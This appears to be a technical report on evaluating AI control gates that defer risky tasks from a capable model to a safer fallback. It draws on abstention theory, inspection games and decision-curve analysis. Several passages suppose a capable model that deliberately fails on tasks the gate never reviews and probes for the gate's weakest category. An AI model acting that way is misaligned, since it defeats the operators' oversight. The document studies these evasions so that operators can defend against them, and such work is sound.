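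### What guarantees against chosen cases cost

Theorists have studied a similar problem, in which a classifier can abstain from judging cases that an opponent may have chosen. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out that if the classifier cannot abstain, the opponent can find one case it gets wrong and repeat it. Their method trains a classifier, then looks for other rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree with the classifier on many of the new cases. It abstains where they disagree.

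This limits both the error rate and the share of ordinary cases rejected, whatever the opponent picks, but the limit improves more slowly with data. If *d* measures the complexity of the rules the classifier can learn (its VC dimension) and *n* is the number of training cases, the limit shrinks like √(*d*/*n*), compared with *d*/*n* when new cases resemble the old ones. With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, these are 1% and 0.01%. With the theorem's constants included, the limit is about 6% for errors and 6% for needless rejections. Rejections can rise further by the share of cases the opponent changes, so an opponent who changes 30% of cases could raise them to about 36%.

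The method also needs a batch of new, unlabelled cases, because a suspicious cluster is visible only when the cases are examined together. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that such cases are provably necessary for a guarantee this general. A gate that has to decide immediately could run the method at the end of each day, but would find some failures only after they had happened.

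Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a classifier that handles cases one at a time. An opponent can insert any number of cases into a stream of ordinary ones, and the classifier is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted case. If the classifier knows the distribution of ordinary cases, its total number of mistakes and needless abstentions over *T* cases grows no faster than *d*² log *T*, a bound that doubles when *T* rises from a thousand to a million.

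Without that knowledge, avoiding mistakes can require many more abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that, even for some very simple rules, an opponent can always force either at least *T*^α ÷ 32 mistakes or at least *T*^(1−α) ÷ 2 needless abstentions on average over *T* cases, for any α between 0 and 1. Over a million cases, keeping mistakes below about 31 can require 500 needless abstentions, and keeping them below about one can require 15,800.

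Yu and Blanchard prove that their algorithm keeps both numbers growing more slowly than *T* for rules in general when the opponent fixes the cases in advance. When the opponent reacts to earlier decisions, they prove this only for certain kinds of rules, such as linear ones. An agent that can see which of its actions the gate has blocked is closer to the second kind of opponent.

These results don't transfer directly to a safety gate. They assume that one of the rules the classifier can learn is exactly right and, in the main versions, that the classifier is given the true answer after every case. Operators may never learn whether a subtle code change was harmful. Not penalizing abstention is also too generous when a capable model picks real users' tasks to fail on, since deferring those tasks still loses usefulness. The true loss of usefulness is probably greater than the theorems indicate.

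### Why a gate may need some randomness

The harm-budget rule defers the tasks where deferral avoids the most harm per unit of usefulness lost. This rule is best when the harm estimates are right, but a model that chooses where to fail can make them wrong by failing on tasks the rule never defers.

Suppose a person can review 100 of every 1,000 tasks and recognises every failure they review. One hundred tasks are risky, with a 5% rate of accidental failure, and the other 900 are ordinary, with a rate of 0.1%. If the person reviews all the risky tasks, only 0.9 accidental failures remain on average, but deliberate failures on ordinary tasks are never caught. If the person instead reviews 80 risky tasks and 20 ordinary ones chosen at random, about 1.9 accidental failures remain on average, but a model that deliberately fails on 30 ordinary tasks has about a 49% chance of being caught at least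 once.

Inspection games, a branch of game theory, analyse this choice. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain that inspection becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data. Their examples include arms control and auditing. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that no fixed plan is stable in the basic version. One side would always prefer to switch, so both end up choosing partly at random.

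von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives exact formulas for an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods. Take two tasks and one review, and suppose a successful violation gains the model 1 and a caught one costs it 1. If the reviewer always checks the same task, the model fails on the other and gains 1. The best plan is to review the first task with probability 1/3 and otherwise review the second. A model that fails on the first task then gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. One that waits also gains 1/3, because a third of the time the review has already been used. With ten tasks and three reviews, the reviewer should check the first task with a probability of 26%, and a model that wants to fail once gains 0.48.

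If the inspector publicly commits to the random schedule, the other side does best to comply while inspections remain. But the result depends on violators wanting to avoid being caught, and on the inspection detecting every violation it covers. An operator can disrupt a model's plans by withdrawing it when it is caught, but it is uncertain whether a given model would take that into account. The results also apply only to a reviewer who examines what the capable model did, not to a gate that defers the task before the model acts.

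### Are worst-case figures too pessimistic to guide use?

Goel and colleagues themselves describe bounds for fully adversarial data as very pessimistic and often vacuous in practice. The 6% limit calculated from Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem would be useless to a service whose measured failure rate is 0.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, because upper bounds may lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations.

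Under the harm-budget rule, using an upper bound on the harm rate can make the gate defer tasks mainly because they haven't been tested enough. Suppose 300 tests of one kind of task found no harm, the operator's best estimate of the harm rate is 0.1%, and a unit of harm counts as much as 10 units of usefulness. Suppose also that the fallback does no harm and that deferring a task loses 0.05 units of usefulness. At the best estimate, deferring prevents expected harm equal to 0.01 units of usefulness, which doesn't justify the loss. At the upper bound of 1%, deferring appears to prevent harm equal to 0.10 units, so the gate defers every task of this kind.

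This is a good argument against using a worst-case figure as the expected rate, but the figure is still worth calculating because the average and the worst case can favour different gates. Suppose one gate catches 95% of failures on average and 20% in its weakest category, and a second catches 90% on average and 70% in its weakest. The first is better if all failures are accidents. If more than about one failure in eleven is deliberate and falls in the weakest category, the second lets fewer failures through. An operator can have a view on whether deliberate failures are that common without knowing the exact share.

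Reports should give the average and worst-case safety figures together and state who or what selects the cases for each. The average applies when chance or ordinary use determines where failures occur, and the worst case applies when an attacker or the capable model does.

### How bad the failures are, and who causes them

A leak of the company's source code counts the same as an overwritten file in a failure rate. In the last example, if each deliberate failure does ten times as much harm as an accident, the second gate becomes better once about one failure in a hundred is deliberate, rather than one in eleven.

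An average severity score can hide as much as a single failure rate. It treats one incident rated 10 as equal to ten incidents rated 1, and nothing in Anthropic's harm scale supports that. Counting incidents above a few fixed severity levels avoids this assumption, but each level then needs its own upper bound. If 300 tests produce six minor failures and no severe ones, the upper bound is about 4% for all failures and 1% for severe ones.

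Methods that add up severity need far more data. Suppose a minor incident counts as 1, the worst possible incident counts as 1,000, and the harm budget is an average of 0.01 per task. Conformal risk control then needs about 100,000 calibration cases before it can approve any threshold other than the most cautious one, because it has to allow for the next case being the worst possible.

Harm can also build up over several actions. Von Stengel's model lets successive violations differ in value, as when the last of several thefts completes the material for a nuclear bomb. If the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to its value, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on those values or on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps an operator who doesn't know what has already got past the gate. The result no longer applies if the worst failures carry no larger penalty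 than the others.

The total also has to include the fallback's harm, which in simulations has determined whether a change made a system safer or more dangerous. The simplest way to include it is to test the whole system and count every harmful action, whichever model took it. If a test of 30,000 tasks finds no harmful actions, it supports an overall rate of harmful actions below 0.01%.

That figure holds only at the tested deferral rate. If the gate sent 5% of those tasks to the fallback, the fallback handled 1,500, which is enough to exclude only failure rates above 0.2% for the fallback. At that deferral rate, the fallback could add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If a stricter threshold or a change in the tasks raised the deferral rate to 50%, the fallback could add up to 0.1 points, ten times the rate that the original test supported for the whole system.

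## What should a report contain?

An operator choosing between two deferring systems needs to know how much work each gets done, how much harm each lets through, and how reliable those figures are.

### A proposed minimum report

The seven items below are a proposal, not an established standard.

| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Usefulness and harm of the capable model alone and of the fallback alone | Running a gate when one of the models by itself would do better |
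| A curve of usefulness against harm as the threshold moves | Judging a gate by a setting that the operator can change |
| Usefulness at a harm budget fixed in advance | Picking the budget at which a favoured system looks best |
| The deferral rate, with its unit, and the gap on deferred tasks | Assuming that more deferral means more lost usefulness |
| Results by domain | Overlooking users who nearly always get the fallback |
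| Intervals | Mistaking luck for a real difference |
| How the evaluator selected the harmful cases | Treating a catch rate on unrepresentative cases as the live rate |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists what AI developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities and gives a reason for each item. Some of its items also apply here, such as stating which safety measures were active during a test, because a score with classifiers active, like those Anthropic publishes for Fable 5.2, can't serve as the score of the capable model alone. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their checklist covers the quality of reporting, not of testing. Similarly, a developer could supply all seven items in this report's list and still have run a poor test.

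Setting the harm budget in advance matters most when two curves cross. In the earlier example, the sharp gate and the vague gate each did better over part of the range, so a developer who chose the budget afterwards could make either gate look better.

### Two gates, reported in full

Suppose the capable model solves 80% of tasks and the fallback solves 50%. An evaluator runs both models on the same 1,000 ordinary tasks, then tests two gates on the same 1,000 harmful attempts by the capable model. The table gives the results at the threshold each gate's developer chose, with 95% intervals in brackets.

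| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks deferred | 10% | 15% |
| Tasks solved | 74% (71–77) | 78% (75–81) |
| Usefulness cost (points) | 6 (4.5–7.5) | 2 (0.9–3.1) |
| Gap on deferred tasks (points) | 60 (50–70) | 13.3 (7–20) |
| Share of gap kept | 80% (75–85) | 93% (90–97) |
| Harmful attempts missed | 4.0% (2.9–5.4) | 2.5% (1.6–3.7) |

Gate B defers 50% more tasks than Gate A, yet it solves more tasks and misses fewer harmful attempts. It solves more because the gap between the capable AI and the fallback is smaller on the tasks it defers. Gate A defers tasks that the fallback usually fails, and loses twice as much usefulness as random deferral would at the same rate. Gate B loses less than half as much as random deferral would at its own rate.

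A report should also include the harm done by each model alone. Without a gate, all 1,000 harmful attempts would succeed. Suppose the fallback did no harm in a test of 3,000 tasks, so its harm rate is probably below 0.1%. Suppose also that the capable model attempts harm in 1% of live tasks. Per million tasks, Gate A then lets through 400 harmful attempts and Gate B lets through 250. Gate B also sends 50,000 more tasks to the fallback, which could add about 50 harmful incidents, but Gate B would still be safer overall.

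The next table shows what happens as each operator moves the threshold. The people responsible have set a harm budget of 30 missed attempts per 1,000.

| Setting | A: deferred | A: missed per 1,000 | A: solved | B: deferred | B: missed per 1,000 | B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 5% | 70 | 77% | 8% | 45 | 79.2% |
| Developer's choice | 10% | 40 | 74% | 15% | 25 | 78% |
| At the harm budget | 14% | 30 | 71.5% | 13% | 30 | 78.4% |
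| Strictest | 20% | 22 | 68% | 25% | 15 | 75% |

Gate B leads Gate A by 6.9 points at the harm budget, compared with 4 points at the developers' settings. The 4-point gap understates Gate B's lead because, at those settings, Gate A caused more harm than the budget allows.

A report should also give results by domain, because an average can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks are about computer security, and Gate A defers 80 of those but only 20 of the other 800. If the gap on the deferred tasks is 60 points in both groups, security users lose 24 points of usefulness and everyone else loses 1.5, although the average loss is 6. Gate B might defer 15% of the tasks in each group, and both groups would lose about 2 points.

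### What the intervals can settle

The two gates' intervals for tasks solved overlap, but the difference between them may still not be luck, because both gates handled the same tasks and their results can differ only on tasks that at least one of them deferred. Suppose the capable model would have failed 2 of the deferred tasks that the fallback solved for Gate A, and 5 of those it solved for Gate B. The 95% interval for Gate B's 4-point lead is then 2.1 to 5.9 points at its widest, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. The evaluator should therefore report an interval for the difference as well as one for each system. The precision gained by using the same tasks also helps explain why Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against comparing models on results from different datasets.

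The difference in harm is less certain. If the gates missed 15 attempts in common, the interval for Gate B's advantage runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points. If they missed none in common, it runs from −0.1 to 3.1, so Gate B might not be safer. A reader who sees only the two miss rates can't tell which case applies, so the report should include the number of attempts that both gates missed.

Some decision theorists think intervals have little bearing on a choice that can't wait. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of someone hurrying home whose records show one bus route averaging 30 minutes and another 35. They should take the faster route even if the difference isn't statistically significant. By the same reasoning, an operator who has to pick a gate today should pick Gate B. Intervals are still useful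 for deciding whether to test further, as Vickers and colleagues accept, and for checking whether a gate meets a budget. A gate that missed 30 of 1,000 test attempts could easily have a true miss rate above 3%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is within the 3% budget, a gate with a threshold fixed beforehand should miss no more than about 20.

### Where the harmful cases came from

An evaluator can take harmful cases from real incidents, ask testers to write them, or record what the capable model tries to do in experiments. Each source can favour one gate. For instance, if all 1,000 attempts were actions that an older version of Gate A had blocked, Gate A would probably look better than it is, because the test would leave out everything the older version missed.

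Evaluators also tend to include extra examples of rare kinds of harm to have enough to measure. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test attempts belong to a category that makes up only 5% of live attempts. Gate A misses 35 attempts in that category and 5 of the rest, while Gate B misses 10 and 15. Gate B therefore misses fewer attempts in the test, 25 against 40. But when each category is weighted by how common it is in live use, Gate A has the lower miss rate, at 1.3% against about 3%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study everyone who developed a disease but only a sample of those who didn't. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends weighting the results of such studies, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts decision curve analysis, one of the main evaluation methods, for use with them.

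Because the capable model may choose which category to fail in, the report should also give the miss rate in the worst category.

### Comparing systems when the exchange rate is uncertain

Gate B beats Gate A at any harm budget that both could meet. Choosing is harder when the system that solves more tasks also does more harm, because the answer depends on how many solved tasks are worth giving up to prevent one incident, and few operators could state that number exactly.

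Doctors have a similar difficulty. Vickers and Elkin proposed a solution in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which starts from the risk of disease at which a patient would want treatment. Suppose a doctor would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor then accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, and the risk threshold is 10%. For a group of patients:

*net benefit = cancers found − unnecessary biopsies ÷ unnecessary biopsies accepted per cancer*

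In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of those cancers but also flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. With a 10% threshold, the doctor accepts 9 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so the test's net benefit is 40 − 90 ÷ 9, or 30. The net benefit is zero if every man has a biopsy (100 − 900 ÷ 9) or if none does. With a 5% threshold, the doctor accepts 19 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found. The net benefit is then about 35 with the test and about 53 if every man has a biopsy, so a patient who is very worried about cancer should have the biopsy without taking the test.

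A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. For a deferring system, the equivalent of the threshold is λ, the exchange rate from the harm-budget rule:

*net benefit = tasks solved − λ × harmful incidents*

Here, "treat everyone" means always using the fallback, and "treat no one" means always using the capable model. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 tasks, with each gate at whichever of the four settings is best for that λ. It assumes that 1% of tasks contain a harmful attempt and that the fallback does no harm.

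| λ | Capable model alone | Gate A | Gate B | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 7,630 | 7,875 | 5,000 |
| 100 | −2,000 | 7,000 | 7,550 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | −92,000 | 4,600 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | −992,000 | −15,200 | −7,500 | 5,000 |

Operators who are sure only that λ is between 10 and 1,000 can still choose Gate B, but they need a rough value to set its threshold, because Gate B does best by deferring 8% of tasks when λ is 10 and 25% when λ is 1,000. Gate A keeps most of the capable model's advantage in usefulness over the fallback, but when λ is 1,000 it is worse than using the fallback for everything. When λ is 10,000, no setting of either gate is worth running. This last result depends heavily on the fallback causing no incidents, because a single incident in 10,000 tasks would lower its net benefit from 5,000 to −5,000.

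### Limits of decision curves

An operator can't find the right exchange rate from a decision curve. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a cancer model that looks useful at thresholds of 25–50%. Its developers might recommend using it there, but doctors typically order a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where using the model does more harm than giving everyone a biopsy. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* explains that the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of treatment, and data on risk and disease don't include these. So an operator should choose the range of λ before looking at the results.

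Net benefit can't simply be averaged across exchange rates, either. In the table above, Gate B's four values average about 3,500 and the fallback's average 5,000, although the fallback is best in only one row. The last row dominates the comparison because it weights harm so heavily. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding up net benefit across thresholds requires specific assumptions about costs, and that the area under a decision curve has no clear meaning.

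Letting each gate use its best setting also makes the results optimistic. Millard and colleagues recommend plotting these best-case results next to a model's actual curve, because the gap between them is the possible gain from better-calibrated scores. An evaluator can reduce the optimism by choosing the settings on one set of cases and measuring net benefit on another.

A decision curve also assumes the same benefit and cost for every patient, as Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*. They construct two models with almost identical curves for a whole population. In one subgroup, the net benefit is 0.202 with the first model and 0.143 with the second. In another subgroup, which has a different threshold, it is 0.140 with the first and 0.191 with the second. They recommend a separate curve for each subgroup.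 A company that runs a coding service and a support service should likewise report a curve for each, since an incident may be much worse in one than in the other.

### Areas restricted to acceptable settings

A report can also summarize a curve by averaging usefulness over only the harm rates that the people responsible might accept. If they might accept between 25 and 40 missed attempts per 1,000, the average over that range is 72.0% of tasks solved for Gate A and 78.5% for Gate B. Unlike AURC and AUGRC, this average ignores settings that nobody would use. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) applies a similar method to medical tests, with limits on both kinds of error.

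Van Calster and colleagues object to such limits. If a test must find at least 90% of cancers, the implied threshold depends on how common the cancer is and how many false alarms the test gives, so the exchange rate differs between hospitals. A cap on missed attempts has the same weakness, because the harm it permits depends on how common attempts are. Stating the budget as incidents per live task removes that ambiguity, though it still ignores harm just below the limit and rules out harm just above it.

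Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, put the limits on the exchange rate instead. They tested models that predict breast cancer, for which recommended treatment thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One model had the worst average loss over all thresholds (0.193, compared with about 0.156 for the others) but the best within the recommended range (0.0123, compared with 0.0153). Their averages are interpretable because they scale costs consistently across thresholds, unlike a plain average of net benefit.

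If a regulator or company policy sets a limit on harm, usefulness at that budget is the natural measure, with a restricted average if the budget is still uncertain. If the operator can trade harm against usefulness, net benefit over a range of λ is better because it includes the value of reducing harm below the limit.

### One number, and the cost of a curve

Managers and regulators may reasonably need one number. The best one to give them is usefulness at the harm budget, stated next to the capable model's score, for example "78.4% of tasks solved within the harm budget, against 80% with no gate". That is enough when one system is better over the whole plausible range, as Gate B is. When two curves cross, which system is better depends on where they are compared, and a single number hides this from the reader. Medical researchers haven't found one number that suffices even for simple yes-or-no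 predictions. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and recommended a core set of four measures and plots.

A full curve often takes less work to produce than it seems. Once both models have attempted 1,000 tasks and the gate has scored them, the evaluator can calculate the results at every threshold without running anything again. Adding a second gate for the same models requires only new scores. Vickers and colleagues note that a decision curve needs just one further input, the reasonable range of thresholds.

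Producing a curve takes a lot of compute when agents switch models partway through a task, because a stricter threshold may hand over the work at an earlier step, and the evaluator then has to run the fallback again. For these agents, three or four thresholds near the harm budget are enough. A live service can use shadow runs on a random sample of its deferred tasks.

### What only auditors should see

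The strongest objection to a detailed report is that it could help attackers. They could learn where to concentrate from a table of miss rates by narrow category, and so could a capable model that reads published documents. McCaslin and colleagues propose a solution for biological tests that would also work here. The developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

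Most of the proposed report can still be public. It can include both models' usefulness, the deferral rate and usefulness cost in broad domains, overall harm rates with intervals, and usefulness at the harm budget, since these reveal little that an attacker could use. Only auditors should see miss rates in narrow categories, the harmful cases, the gate's scores for those cases, and the gate's exact threshold. The public report should describe in general terms how the evaluator selected the cases, and auditors should get the full procedure.

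The auditor's statement should include figures where they are safe to disclose. For example, the auditor could confirm that the gate caught at least 85% of attempts in every category with 200 or more cases, without naming the weakest category. The auditor should also state whether the developer fixed the harm budget before testing.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already give details of their evaluations to national AI safety institutes, but that testing before release sometimes takes place under severe time pressure. An auditor with a few days may only be able to check the developer's arithmetic. With more time, it could test the gate on its own harmful cases, which would be a much stronger check because the developer can't tune the gate to cases it hasn't seen.

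### When the deferral rate is enough

The deferral rate is useful for detecting changes in a single system. Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day and normally defers about 500, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 30. If it defers 620 one day, something has probably changed. Users may have brought a new kind of work, an update may have broken the gate, or the capable model may have started to behave differently. The rate can't show which of these happened, but the jump gives the operator an early reason to investigate.

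A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If the gate stops flagging dangerous database commands in the same week that a hospital starts sending biology questions, the total may stay near 500. Tracking the rate separately for each domain would catch this. The alarm also works only while the capable model, gate and fallback are the same as when the operator measured the normal rate. An operator who replaces any of them needs to measure the normal rate, usefulness and harm again.
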